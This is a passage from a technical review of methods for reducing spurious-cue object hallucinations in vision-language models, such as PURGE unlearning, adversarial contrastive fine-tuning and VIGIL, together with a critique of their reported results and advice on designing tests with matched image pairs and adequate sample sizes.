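| None | 84.2% |
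| Noise added to the picture | 73.9% |
| Picture reduced to 112 × 112 pixels | 75.1% |
| Weaker image encoder | 82.2% |
| Stronger image encoder | 86.4% |

Better visual input clearly helps, but some of the extra errors on blurred pictures could still come from the language model, because it can rely more on learned associations when the picture is unclear. The two-point gain with a stronger encoder is better evidence that the visual features limit accuracy. Neither result isolates the effect of a spurious cue, which would require measuring the false-report gap with each encoder.

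*Staying VIGILant* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite diagnosis, that models often encode the right visual evidence but language expectations then override it. Both explanations can be true of the same model, and Hosseini and colleagues found signs of each. A linear test of the frozen image features can help decide which part to train.

### Contrasting an image with an altered copy

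*Beyond Language Priors* proposes Adversarial Contrastive Fine-Tuning (ACFT), which trains the model on pairs of images that look almost the same to a person but get opposite answers from the model. Each pair starts with a photograph about which the model answers a question correctly. An algorithm then adjusts the pixels in 100 small steps, each in the direction that makes the wrong answer more likely, without changing any colour value by more than 16 on a scale of 255. The original is the positive image and the altered copy is the negative one.

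Let *t* be the embedding of the matching text, and *z*<sup>+</sup> and *z*<sup>−</sup> those of the two images. The contrastive loss is

$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(t,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(t,z^+)/\tau}+e^{\cos(t,z^-)/\tau}}$$

with a temperature τ of 0.05. If the similarities are 0.30 and 0.25, the original's share is e<sup>6</sup>/(e<sup>6</sup> + e<sup>5</sup>) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If training lowers the second similarity to 0.15, the loss falls to 0.05. The full objective adds a quarter of this loss to the ordinary loss on the model's answers. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder, the projector and the language model with LoRA, using 3,000 altered images and 3,000 ordinary ones.

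They then compared ACFT with other training methods on the same model, using 6,000 COCO images and the same budget. One was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two given answers.

| Training | Average POPE accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 85.1% |
| Adversarial training | 84.8% |
| DPO | 84.9% |
| ACFT with false captions as negatives | 84.9% |
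| ACFT with altered images as negatives | 88.1% |

The choice of negative image greatly affects accuracy. Fine-tuning with unrelated photographs as negatives reduced accuracy on the hardest third of POPE from the original model's 77.9% to 48.3%. An unrelated photograph differs from the positive one in almost every way, so the model can lower the loss without learning anything about the object.

POPE has three parts, which differ in how they choose the absent objects. The random part picks any object, the popular part picks common ones, and the adversarial part picks objects that often accompany what is in the picture. The adversarial questions are therefore the closest to the cue-only group. Because half of the questions have the answer "yes", the rate of false reports follows from two published figures:

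$$\text{false reports}=1+\text{recognition rate}-2\times\text{accuracy}$$

By this formula, ACFT lowered LLaVA's false reports from 35% to 22% on the adversarial part and from 14% to 11% on the random part. The difference between the two parts, which roughly approximates the false-report gap, fell from 21 points to 11. This is fairly good evidence that the training weakened associations between objects.

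The gains were less consistent elsewhere. MiniGPT-4, an older model, made far fewer false reports on the adversarial part after training, but it also recognised only 70.8% of the objects present, down from 79.1%. In LLaVA's free descriptions, the share of captions that named an absent object barely changed, from 50.8% to 49.4%. ACFT also can't target a chosen cue. The altered picture of a duck on a lake still shows both the duck and the lake, so training on the pair doesn't teach the model which one to rely on.

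### How PURGE chooses what to retain and forget

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* introduces PURGE, an unlearning method that uses pictures that separate the object from its surroundings. Unlearning trains a model to make certain answers less likely. PURGE puts those answers in a forget set and the answers to preserve in a retain set. It can form these sets in three ways.

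| Version | Retain set | Forget set |
|---|---|---|
| PURGE-D | The object with its background masked, answer "yes" | The background with the object masked, answer "yes" |
| PURGE-H | Pictures that the model answers correctly, with its answers | Pictures that it answers wrongly, with its answers |
| PURGE-M | Concept-only pictures, answer "yes" | Cue-only pictures, answer "yes" |

PURGE-D needs only object outlines, which COCO supplies. It also adds images without the object and trains the model to answer "no" for these, because masked backgrounds alone don't teach it what to answer instead. A variant fills the hole left by the object with generated background.

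PURGE-H questions the model about original photographs and about copies from which software has removed the object. Its forget set contains both false reports and missed objects, so it targets the model's own errors. But the model may have missed a spoon because the spoon was tiny, in which case there is no association to forget. The edits are also unreliable. A separate detector still found the target object in 19.9% of a sample of the edited pictures. The researchers checked a tenth of the data by eye and found no faults, so the detector may have made some of the errors, perhaps by inferring objects from their surroundings.

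PURGE-M uses the method of Hosseini and colleagues to find the strongest cue for each object, then sorts the pictures into the four groups. For boats and water, the retain set has boats without water and the forget set has water without boats. Finding cues and sorting the pictures took almost 17 hours on two graphics processors, compared with just over four hours for the masked version of PURGE-D.

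Leaving out the other two groups is risky because the model could fit this training set by reversing the association. The researchers' results are evidence against a reversal, since accuracy also rose on boats with water and on pictures with neither, but the objective does not prevent one.

### Three ways to make an answer less likely

Write *P* for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and *P*<sub>0</sub> for the probability from a frozen copy of the original. Gradient ascent raises the likelihood of the retain answers *y<sub>r</sub>* and lowers that of the forget answers *y<sub>f</sub>*:

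$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\log P(y_r)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\log P(y_f)$$

The second term has no lower limit, so training can go on reducing an answer's probability long after the model has stopped giving it, and damage other answers on the way. KL-regularised unlearning keeps the same forget term but penalises any change in the model's answers on the retain set:

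$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\log P(y_f)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

For retain examples, this formula rewards the model only for giving its original answer, whether or not that answer is correct. With PURGE-M's sets, nothing in the formula would teach the model to recognise objects it used to miss. Yet the paper reports that this version raised LLaVA's recognition rate on random POPE questions from 54.5% to 92.4%. The actual training may also have included the ordinary retain loss.

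Negative preference optimisation (NPO) measures each forget answer against the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\log P(y_r)+\frac{2\lambda}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\log\left[1+\left(\frac{P(y_f)}{P_0(y_f)}\right)^{\beta}\right]$$

The researchers set λ to 1 and β to 0.1. If the original model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 for a picture of an empty lake, the ratio starts at 1 and the penalty at 20 × log 2 = 13.86. When the probability falls to 0.2, the ratio is 0.25, its tenth root is 0.87, and the penalty is 20 × log 1.87 = 12.52.

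Plain supervised fine-tuning would train the model to answer "no" for the same picture. If the model can answer only "yes" or "no", the two approaches push in the same direction and differ only in strength. The last three columns below give the push on the model's log-odds of "yes", log(*P*/(1 − *P*)).

| Probability of "yes" | NPO penalty | Push from NPO | Push from gradient ascent | Push from supervised training on "no" |
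|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13.86 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 12.52 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 9.96 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Supervised training updates the model most strongly while its answer is wrong and almost stops once the answer is right. The two unlearning objectives, gradient ascent and NPO, do the reverse. NPO's updates eventually weaken, but with β = 0.1 they fall to half the strength of gradient ascent's only when the wrong answer's probability has dropped to about 1/59,000 of its original value. For yes-or-no questions, the formulas therefore give little reason to expect unlearning to work better than ordinary training on the correct answer.

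### What PURGE gained

The researchers trained three models for five passes through about 8,000 retain and 8,000 forget examples from COCO. They froze the image encoder, added LoRA to the language model, and trained the projector in models that had a separate one. PURGE-M with NPO usually did best. The table gives its scores before and after training.

| Test | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen3-VL | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
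| CHAIR: captions that name an absent object (lower is better) | 41.2% → 11.3% | 32.4% → 9.6% | 36.2% → 20.7% |
| POPE: accuracy on whether an object is present, random part | 67.2% → 98.1% | 79.1% → 99.6% | 79.9% → 91.6% |
| Causal-HalBench: accuracy on object questions about original and counterfactual images | 85.6% → 94.6% | 84.7% → 94.1% | 82.3% → 90.4% |
| MM-SpuBench: accuracy on multiple-choice questions with misleading features | 59.7% → 71.9% | 73.8% → 88.7% | 60.1% → 64.3% |

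On AMBER, another test of descriptions, LLaVA's captions covered 61.0% of the objects before training and 74.1% after. The lower CHAIR scores therefore don't seem to come from naming fewer objects, which can lower the score by itself.

The projector is worth training even when the encoder stays frozen. LoRA alone lowered LLaVA's CHAIR score from 41.2% to 29.1%, and training the projector as well lowered it to 11.3%. On MM-SpuBench, LoRA alone raised accuracy by 4.5 points, and training the projector added another 7.7.

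The researchers also applied PURGE to CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder. With PURGE-M and NPO, the model reached 79.6% worst-group accuracy and 90.9% average accuracy on Waterbirds.

#### Did the association get weaker?

Higher accuracy on cue-only pictures doesn't by itself mean the cue matters less. The paper reports accuracy on all four groups for 6,332 COCO training pictures, which is enough to compute both gaps.

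| Group | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen3-VL | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60% → 83% | 70% → 87% | 61% → 72% |
| Concept-only | 52% → 77% | 65% → 80% | 62% → 75% |
| Cue-only | 32% → 59% | 46% → 63% | 47% → 58% |
| Neither | 45% → 70% | 58% → 75% | 58% → 68% |
| Recognition gap, in points | 8 → 6 | 5 → 7 | −1 → −3 |
| False-report gap, in points | 13 → 11 | 12 → 12 | 11 → 10 |

The models became much better at answering the questions, but they improved by nearly the same amount with and without the cue. PURGE hardly changed the associations by the measures used since the first section. In a separate test on pictures without the object, the models falsely reported the object far less often, but a general improvement would also produce that result.

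The starting figures are also surprisingly poor. LLaVA answered "yes" for 60% of pictures with both the object and the cue and 55% of pictures with neither, so it could barely tell the two kinds apart. Qwen3.5 falsely reported the object in 42% of pictures with neither. Hosseini and colleagues, whose method supplied the cues, measured a false-report rate of 0.3% for a Qwen3.5 model on COCO pictures without the cue. Differences in wording, model size or choice of pictures might explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

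#### Problems with the comparisons

All six Waterbirds baselines match, to the decimal, the figures that Yang and colleagues published in 2023. The PURGE paper describes its fine-tuned CLIP baseline as having a trained image encoder and classification layer, which doesn't fit these numbers, because Yang and colleagues froze both encoders and trained only the projection layers. If the PURGE researchers copied these figures, PURGE's 2.1-point lead is over methods that, unlike PURGE, didn't train the whole image encoder. The lead is also small enough to be chance. The table of results on PURGE's own test pictures has a similar problem. It lists RAVL at 70.2% overall and 40.8% on the worst group, which are the figures that Varma and colleagues reported for CLIP models on their own planted associations.

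The paper gives fine-tuned LLaVA's score on MM-SpuBench as 71.9% in its main results, but as 78.3% in its count of individual answers that changed. The higher figure also matches the average of three runs on half as much training data, but the scores for the nine question categories support the lower one. No category improved by more than 13.8 points, so if each question belongs to one category, the overall score could have risen from 59.7% to 71.9% (12.2 points) but not to 78.3% (18.6 points).

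The POPE results are stranger. This table applies the formula for false reports to both papers' figures for LLaVA.

| Model | Objects recognised, adversarial part | False reports, random | False reports, popular | False reports, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, original | 91.1% | 14% | 18% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.5 after ACFT | 90.5% | 11% | 9% | 22% |
| LLaVA-1.6, original | 55.2% | 20% | 14% | 0% |
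| LLaVA-1.6 after PURGE-M | 91.7% | 0% | 3% | 6% |

In the figures from Xu and colleagues, the original model makes the most false reports on the adversarial part of POPE, which is designed to provoke them. In the PURGE paper, the original model's false-report rate is 0% on that part and 20% on random objects. PURGE therefore increased false reports on the adversarial part, and accuracy rose there only because the model missed fewer objects. Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 show the same reversed order before training. The reversal seems more likely to come from an error in the baseline evaluation than from the way all three models associate objects.

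#### Shared questions and photographs

PURGE trains on the question "Is there a … in the image?", and POPE and Causal-HalBench use the same wording. The original model misses 45% of the objects, possibly because it is bad at answering this kind of question, and training on 16,000 examples would help with that whatever they showed. CHAIR, which uses image descriptions, and MM-SpuBench, which uses questions with four options, are more informative because their formats differ from the training question.

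The training photographs and the CHAIR test photographs also come from the same collection, COCO. PURGE trains on pictures from the 2017 training set, and CHAIR uses the 2017 validation set, which the researchers kept out of training. The paper doesn't identify the photographs in its POPE test, but the standard version of POPE uses COCO's 2014 validation set, most of which is now in the 2017 training set. Some POPE photographs could therefore have been in the training data, and anyone repeating the test should compare the image numbers first.

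### Preference training with and without the picture

VIGIL, the method in *Staying VIGILant*, builds on DPO. Each training example has a picture, a question, a preferred answer and a worse one. DPO trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the worse one, but the model can often do this from the text alone. For example, it can favour an answer that says a banana is yellow without using the picture.

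VIGIL therefore runs the model a second time with the picture hidden. It leaves the image in the input but blocks the attention through which the words receive information from it. The difference between the two runs is the visual information gain of the answer *y*:

$$\text{gain}=\log\frac{P(y\mid\text{picture visible})}{P(y\mid\text{picture hidden})}$$

An answer with a probability of 0.9 with the picture and 0.8 without it has a gain of 0.12. If the second probability is 0.3, the gain is 1.10. VIGIL adds a loss that rewards a larger gain. With *r* for the ratio of an answer's probability to its probability under the original model, this loss equals

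$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CVD}}=\log\left[1+\left(\frac{r_{\text{hidden}}}{r_{\text{visible}}}\right)^{\beta}\right]$$

If the probability with the picture visible stays the same, this is NPO's forget penalty without the factor in front. VIGIL in effect trains the model to forget the correct answer when the picture is hidden.

The loss has a weight of 1 − tanh|gain|, so it counts less for answers that already depend on the picture. The weight is 0.88 for the first example above and 0.20 for the second. But because the formula uses the absolute value, an answer whose probability is 0.3 with the picture and 0.9 without it also has a weight of 0.20, although a model in this situation needs the correction most.

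On the adversarial part of POPE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 80.5 after supervised fine-tuning, 82.8 after DPO was added, and 86.9 with VIGIL. Removing the comparison with the hidden picture lowered VIGIL's score on the random part from 88.5 to 85.3. Blocking attention worked better than replacing the picture with a black one (86.9 against 84.7 on the adversarial part), perhaps because a black picture is unusual input.

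Some of these figures need checking. DPO's score on the random part is 86.2 in one of the paper's tables and 82.8 in another, which puts VIGIL's lead at either 2.3 or 5.7 points. The three adversarial scores for LLaVA-OneVision are also identical to those for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Even if the scores are right, VIGIL addresses only part of the problem. A model that reports a duck because the picture shows a lake is using the picture, so its answer can have a high information gain. VIGIL also creates deliberately worse answers by having the original model add plausible details that are not in the picture. These answers could teach the model not to report a duck on an empty lake, but only if the data include pictures of lakes without ducks.

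A version for spurious cues could replace the hidden picture with a counterfactual image, so that the model has to give "There is a duck" a higher probability for the duck on the lake than for the same lake with the duck removed. Xiao and colleagues suggest such object-level changes as future work. The edited pictures would need the same safeguards against visible traces of editing as any others.

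### Separating object and context inside the model

*Causal-LLaVA* (2025) attributes hallucinations to entangled representations. When two things often occur together in training, the model's internal vectors for them can overlap. The method tries to separate the object's representation from that of its context.

This could help for the same reason as in a dual encoder. If the part of the features that represents the lake is at right angles to the direction for "duck", it no longer raises the score for "duck", but the model can still use it to answer questions about the lake.

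This kind of separation acts on the representation, whereas supervised fine-tuning only rewards the final answer. But a model with perfectly separate vectors could still learn to say "duck" whenever the lake vector is present, because its language model can recombine them. The two gaps in the model's answers are therefore still the test of whether separation worked.

### Compared with supervised fine-tuning

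| Training | What the model learns from | What it can still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The correct answer to each picture | It can use the cue wherever the cue predicts the answer |
| PURGE | Answers to keep and answers to avoid | It can reverse the association if two groups are missing |
| ACFT | A picture and a slightly altered copy | It can rely on a stable feature of the cue |
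| VIGIL | The same answer with and without the picture | It can rely on the cue in the picture |
| Causal-LLaVA | Separate representations of object and context | Its language model can link them again |

The evidence that these methods beat supervised fine-tuning is uneven. ACFT has the clearest comparison, beating it by three points with the same images and budget. VIGIL adds preference training to a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, so DPO is a fairer comparison. The PURGE paper compares its models with the untrained originals but not with models trained on the correct answers to the same 16,000 questions, so we can't tell whether unlearning contributed anything.

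In *Beyond Spurious Signals*, Wu, Huang and Wu (2025) fine-tuned models to detect sarcasm and sentiment in posts with pictures. They first considered a penalty that subtracts the predictions made from misleading context alone, but this required three runs of the model per training step and could be numerically unstable. They instead gave each context-only input the reversed label and used ordinary supervised training, with one run per example. Because automatically made examples can be wrong, they used a context-only picture only if the model gave the correct label a probability at least 0.1 lower for that picture than for the full input.

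For an object question, the reversed label is the correct answer. For example, the answer to "Is there a duck?" is "no" when the lake is empty. Supervised fine-tuning on all four groups is therefore the natural method to try first, and any other method should have to outperform it on the same pictures. Unlearning is more useful when someone knows which words are wrong but has no correct text to replace them, as with a long description that is accurate except for mentioning a duck that isn't there.

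## Testing behaviour on images that separate concept from cue

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on edited photographs to break its association between ducks and lakes, and the model then answers every training question correctly. It may have learned to recognise ducks, or it may have learned a surface feature of the training images, such as the smooth patch that an editing program leaves where a duck used to be. Either would produce the same answers on the training images, so a useful test needs images on which the answers would differ.

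### Five tests of increasing strength

| Test images | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures of ducks and lakes, edited in the same way | The model hasn't just memorised the training pictures | It may use traces of the editing |
| Pictures from another editor or generator | It doesn't depend on the traces of one program | It may depend on flaws that edited pictures share |
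| Unedited photographs from all four groups | The correction works on real pictures | The model may have replaced the lake with another cue |
| Ducks with and without other cues, such as reeds or a jetty | The model has become better at recognising the duck itself | Its associations for other concepts may be as strong as before |
| Other concepts with their own cues | The training had a general effect | The model may simply reject likely answers more often |

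New test images made with the same editing program as the fine-tuning images are the easiest to produce but the least informative. For example, BAP with random anchors did well on images of pasted birds but failed on real photographs.

A concept usually has more than one misleading cue, so it is important to test cues other than the one corrected. In UrbanCars, both the background and an object beside the car are misleading, so a researcher can correct a model for one and check whether it now relies more on the other. Testing other concepts is necessary only to support a claim that the training had a general effect, so a company that needs to find pacifiers in product photographs can skip it.

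*Escaping the SpuriVerse* does make a general claim. Its researchers fine-tuned models on 70% of their 124 associations and tested them on another 20%, or about 25 associations. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Fine-tuning images | Unseen associations, original photographs | Unseen associations, generated images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 41.9% | 81.2% |
| Original photographs with a misleading cue | 45.6% | 45.1% | 81.4% |
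| Generated images with a misleading cue | 78.4% | 75.6% | 67.2% |
| Generated images with a misleading cue, plus ordinary examples | 64.8% | 64.6% | 74.5% |

The model trained on generated images did well on original photographs of associations it had never trained on, a harder test because both the type of image and the associations differed from its training data. Instructing the untrained model to describe misleading features and then disregard them had a smaller effect, raising its accuracy on all 124 original photographs from 37.9% to 51.6%.

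But the cue is misleading in every training image, so the model could have learned to reject whatever answer the scene suggests. That would also explain the loss of 14 points on ordinary questions. Asking the same questions about pictures without the misleading cue would help separate the two explanations, because a model that had learned to reject likely answers would do badly on those pictures.

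### Four groups and matched pairs

The core test combines the four groups with matched pairs. Starting from one photograph of a duck on a lake, an editor can replace the lake with grass, remove the duck, or do both. Together with the original, these edits give one image for each group.

Two versions that differ only in the background form a cue pair, and the answer to "Is there a duck?" should be the same for both. Two versions that differ only in the duck form an object pair, and the answer should be "yes" with the duck and "no" without it. Each set of four contains two pairs of each kind. Three rates then describe the model's behaviour (for a dual encoder, "yes" means choosing the duck's caption):

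$$\text{false-alarm rate}=\frac{\text{cue-only images answered "yes"}}{\text{all cue-only images}}$$

$$\text{cue-change rate}=\frac{\text{cue pairs with two different answers}}{\text{all cue pairs}}$$

$$\text{object-change rate}=\frac{\text{object pairs with both answers right}}{\text{all object pairs}}$$

A model that relies only on the duck has a false-alarm rate and a cue-change rate of 0% and an object-change rate of 100%. The next table gives invented results for 100 sets of four pictures. The four middle columns give the number of "yes" answers.

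| Model | Duck on lake | Duck on grass | Empty lake | Empty grass | Cue-change rate | Object-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95 | 70 | 40 | 5 | 33% | 61% |
| After a fairly good correction | 92 | 86 | 12 | 4 | 12% | 82% |
| Always answers "no" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Answers "yes" to any lake | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Recognises only the duck | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

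The model that always answers "no" has a false-alarm rate of zero on images of empty lakes, compared with 40% before training and 12% for the corrected model. It also passes the test on cue pairs, because its answer never changes. Its failure shows only on images that contain a duck, through either the recognition rate or the object pairs.

Comparing the answers within each matched pair also shows changes that cancel out in an average. If removing the lake changes ten answers from "yes" to "no" and ten others from "no" to "yes", the average effect is zero even though 20 answers changed. Causal-HalBench, one of the tests in *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*, compares average accuracy on original and counterfactual images. For questions about contextual objects, LLaVA's accuracy was 80.2% on the originals and 75.7% on the counterfactuals.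 After training with PURGE-M, these figures were 91.3% and 89.6%.

The difference between the averages shrank from 4.5 points to 1.7. But if each original question has one counterfactual version, the trained model could have got one version right and the other wrong for anywhere from 1.7% to 19.1% of the questions. The upper figure is the sum of the two error rates, and it would apply if the model never got both versions of a question wrong. Reporting the actual share would remove this uncertainty.

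### PURGE's test without the object

One test in the PURGE paper uses only pictures that show the target object's usual surroundings without the object itself. The table gives the rate of false reports before training and after training with each version of PURGE, all with negative preference optimisation.

| Test pictures | Original model | PURGE-D | PURGE-H | PURGE-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object masked | 61.2% | 12.3% | 18.1% | 21.4% |
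| Object removed and the gap filled | 64.8% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 22.5% |
| Cue-only photographs | 56.0% | 14.9% | 17.3% | 19.8% |

False reports fell from 56–65% to 12–23%. PURGE-D, which trains on masked pictures, did best on all three kinds of image, although PURGE-M usually leads on the paper's main benchmarks. Part of PURGE-D's advantage may come from training on masks, since it led PURGE-M by 9 points on masked pictures and 5 on cue-only photographs. But it can't have learned only to answer "no" to masked patches, because it also did better on the cue-only photographs, which have no masks.

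The rest of the lead may come from the extra pictures that teach PURGE-D to answer "no" when the object is absent, but these pictures could also make it answer "no" too readily. That would fit the results on the random part of POPE, where LLaVA recognised 89.9% of the objects after PURGE-D and 96.2% after PURGE-M. The object-absent test can't detect this problem, because a model that always answered "no" would have a false-report rate of zero.

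The exact rates are uncertain for two reasons. First, some edited pictures may still contain the target object, since the detector found it in 20% of PURGE-H's pictures and about 7% of PURGE-D's. If the detector was right and the test pictures have the same fault, even a perfect model would have a "false-report" rate of about 20% on the filled pictures, close to the rate for all three versions. Second, the results for cue-only pictures differ from those of the paper's four-group test, in which PURGE-M still produced false reports on 37% to 42% of cue-only pictures, depending on the model. That test used pictures from the training split, which should have been easier, if anything.

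### When accuracy on old failures misleads

Another common test is to collect questions that the original model got wrong, train on some of them and measure accuracy on the rest. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (Qi and Wang, 2026) examines how much this test reveals. The paper covers errors in general rather than spurious visual cues, but the problems it identifies affect any test set built from a model's failures.

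The dataset contains 2.5 million generated pairs of yes-or-no questions about photographs. The two questions in a pair are about the same photograph, differ in one detail and have opposite answers, for example "Is there exactly one toilet in the image?" and "Are there exactly six toilets in the image?" The pairs cover the presence of objects, colour, position, number and negation. A model passes a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so a model that always answers "no" scores zero. Qwen3-VL-8B failed 22.2% of the pairs.

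One of the researchers checked 100 of these failures and found 45 clear errors by the model, 37 wrong labels and 18 ambiguous cases. Qi and Wang therefore had three other models answer each question from the picture without seeing the label. They kept a pair only if the majority agreed with the label on both questions, which was true of a third of the failures they checked.

They then trained LoRA matrices in the language model on 12,000 of the remaining pairs, mixed in equal parts with ordinary instructions. For most of these instructions, the training target was the original model's answer. The results below are averages over five runs.

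| Test | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on pictures kept out of training | 10.0% | 82.8% |
| The same questions with a black picture | 1.9% | 47.5% |
| Pairs sampled regardless of failure, with labels from a person | 87.4% | 92.4% |
| – position | 66.7% | 96.8% |
| – presence of an object | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| – negation | 88.7% | 79.7% |

The original model scored 10% on its own failures because the test used a slightly different instruction from the one used to collect them.

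#### Why the old failures gave too high a score

Much of the improvement on old failures could be achieved without the image. A simple classifier given only the question text got both answers right for 73.2% of the pairs. For example, the counting questions used the singular only for a count of one, and answering "yes" to singular questions and "no" to plural ones solved 78.7% of the counting pairs.

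A set of old failures also contains almost no examples that the original model got right, so testing on it can't detect what training has broken. The trained model answered 88.9% of the old negation failures correctly, while its accuracy on the sampled negation pairs fell by 9 points. The whole loss came from negations about absent objects, such as "Is there no duck in the image?" for a picture of an empty lake. Accuracy on these fell from 88.0% to 65.9%. Such questions made up only 6.1% of the negation pairs in training but half of those in the sampled test.

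The object-presence results are the most relevant to spurious associations. Training corrected 76.3% of the original model's failures on these questions, but accuracy on the sampled pairs rose by only 0.7 points, or about one pair out of 147. The gain was small because the original model rarely got these questions wrong.

Two comparison models separate the effects of checking labels and of choosing failures.

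| Training pairs | Old failures | Sampled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with checked labels | 82.8% | 92.4% |
| Failures with unchecked labels | 76.0% | 80.8% |
| Random pairs with checked labels | 73.4% | 92.0% |

Training on unchecked labels made the model worse than the original on the sampled pairs. The fine-tuned model answered only 4.0% of the negations about absent objects correctly, and none of the general benchmarks used during development showed the problem. Choosing failures instead of random pairs added about nine points on old failures but almost nothing on the sampled pairs.

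#### New wording and new photographs

The improvement on questions about position was real but depended partly on the wording. On the sampled pairs that the text-only classifier got wrong, accuracy on these questions still rose from 70.8% to 97.5%, so the model must have used the picture. When Qi and Wang paraphrased the sampled position questions, the trained model's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 87.3%, still far above the original model's 62.0%.

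They also tested the model on What'sUp, a collection of photographs that show the same two objects in different arrangements. For 103 photographs of one object under another, they asked whether the first object was under the second and whether it was on the second. The original model answered both questions correctly for 84.5% of the photographs, but the trained model did so for only 26.4%. The trained model almost always correctly answered "yes" to "under", but it also wrongly answered "yes" to "on" for 70.3% of the photographs.

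The same model chose the right caption for every one of these photographs. It also answered 99.6% of the questions correctly when they used "below" and "above", the words in its training data. It could evidently still distinguish the arrangements, and training had damaged only its answers to certain questions. Tests that used only captions, or only the words from training, would have missed the damage.

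Accuracy also fell from 74.3% to 49.6% on a task of choosing between two pictures. Training on the ordinary instructions without the pairs of questions caused a similar drop.

Qi and Wang conclude that training on a model's failures can fix real errors, but that accuracy on held-out failures overstates the improvement. They recommend checking the labels and testing the model on independently labelled pairs sampled whether or not the model failed on them, on tasks that training did not target, and on questions and pictures from another source. Their evidence comes from one model and template-based questions, and one of the researchers supplied all the human labels.

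Object pairs avoid one of these problems. The question is the same with or without the duck in the picture, so a model that uses only the text gives the same answer twice and never gets both right. The other recommendations still apply. Someone testing for a spurious association should sample pictures without first checking which ones the original model got wrong, and should ask about the duck in several ways, including by asking the model to describe the picture.

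### Erased objects in ReactBench

In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) provide test pictures from a source that is probably new to most corrected models. For the co-occurrence part, they searched Visual Genome's annotated photographs for objects that often appear together in the same relation, such as wheels beneath a skateboard. They then used an image-editing model to erase one of the two objects, and people checked the results. This gave 1,595 pictures and 19,140 questions about the erased objects.

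The questions use four kinds of wording. The examples below are shortened, and the accuracies are averages over the models tested.

| Wording | Example for a skateboard without wheels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Are there wheels under the skateboard? | 57.8% |
| Reminder of what is usual | Skateboards usually have wheels. What is under this one? | 69.3% |
| False assumption | What are the wheels made of? | 55.6% |
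| Absurd alternative | Are there wheels or chicken wings under the skateboard? | 31.6% |

Zhou and colleagues expected the reminder to mislead the models, but it gave the highest accuracy. They suggest that it may have made the models more careful. The absurd alternative gave the lowest accuracy, although a wrong answer there may only mean that the model failed to reject both options. The models also averaged 61.5% on yes-or-no questions but 22.1% on questions that required a short answer. The absurd question in the published example requires a short answer, so part of the difference between wordings may come from the format.

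The best model without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 64.5%. The newer Qwen3.5-27B scored 48.0% and LLaVA-1.6-7B scored 29.3%. Step-by-step reasoning raised LLaVA's accuracy by 14.5 points but lowered that of several larger models. Zhou and colleagues tested the models as released, so these results don't measure the effect of a correction. They show that models have plenty of room to improve on erased objects, and that a result from one wording may not hold for another.

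Anyone using the set to judge a correction should use only some of its images. Zhou and colleagues had a language model classify the wrong answers that followed step-by-step reasoning. It attributed 34.8% to the scene, 33.2% to an activity and 26.9% to a visible object that normally has the missing part. Errors of this last kind are less serious than reporting a duck because there is a lake, since it is usually sensible to assume that a skateboard has wheels.

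Asking the same questions about the unedited photographs would pair each edited picture with its original, in which the object is present. This would also catch a model that has learned to answer "no" whatever the picture shows. Such a model could otherwise score well if "no" is usually the right answer.

### Asking a model which feature it would use

MM-SpuBench tests this less directly, by asking the model which of four features is best for identifying an object in a picture. One is a core feature and the other three are spurious. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* argues that the model's choice may not reflect how it identifies the object. For example, a model could choose the lake as the best feature for identifying a duck and still recognise the duck by its shape.

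A model can also choose the core feature on MM-SpuBench while still relying on a spurious cue. It may have learned from text that ducks have webbed feet and choose that option, even though its answer to "Is there a duck?" changes when the lake is removed. LLaVA's higher score on MM-SpuBench after PURGE therefore shows only that the model became better at choosing the core feature, whereas a cue pair tests whether it still relies on the lake.

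### How many pictures a test needs

Accuracy measured on a small group of images proves little, as the published pacifier results show. The percentages suggest that Yang and colleagues used only 26 pacifier pictures, in which case the fine-tuned CLIP's 96.2% means it made one error.

The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true accuracy. With an observed accuracy *p̂* on *n* pictures and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

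$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The interval runs from 81% to 99% for 25 correct answers out of 26, and from 17% to 50% for the original model's 8 out of 26. The improvement is much too large to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain, and the test is too small to rank methods that differ by a few points. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 85% would make at most one error on 26 pictures about 8% of the time. With 192 correct answers out of 200, nearly the same percentage, the interval narrows to between 92% and 98%.

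A model that makes no false alarms on 26 cue-only pictures could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5% at the same confidence takes 59 pictures without a false alarm, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299.

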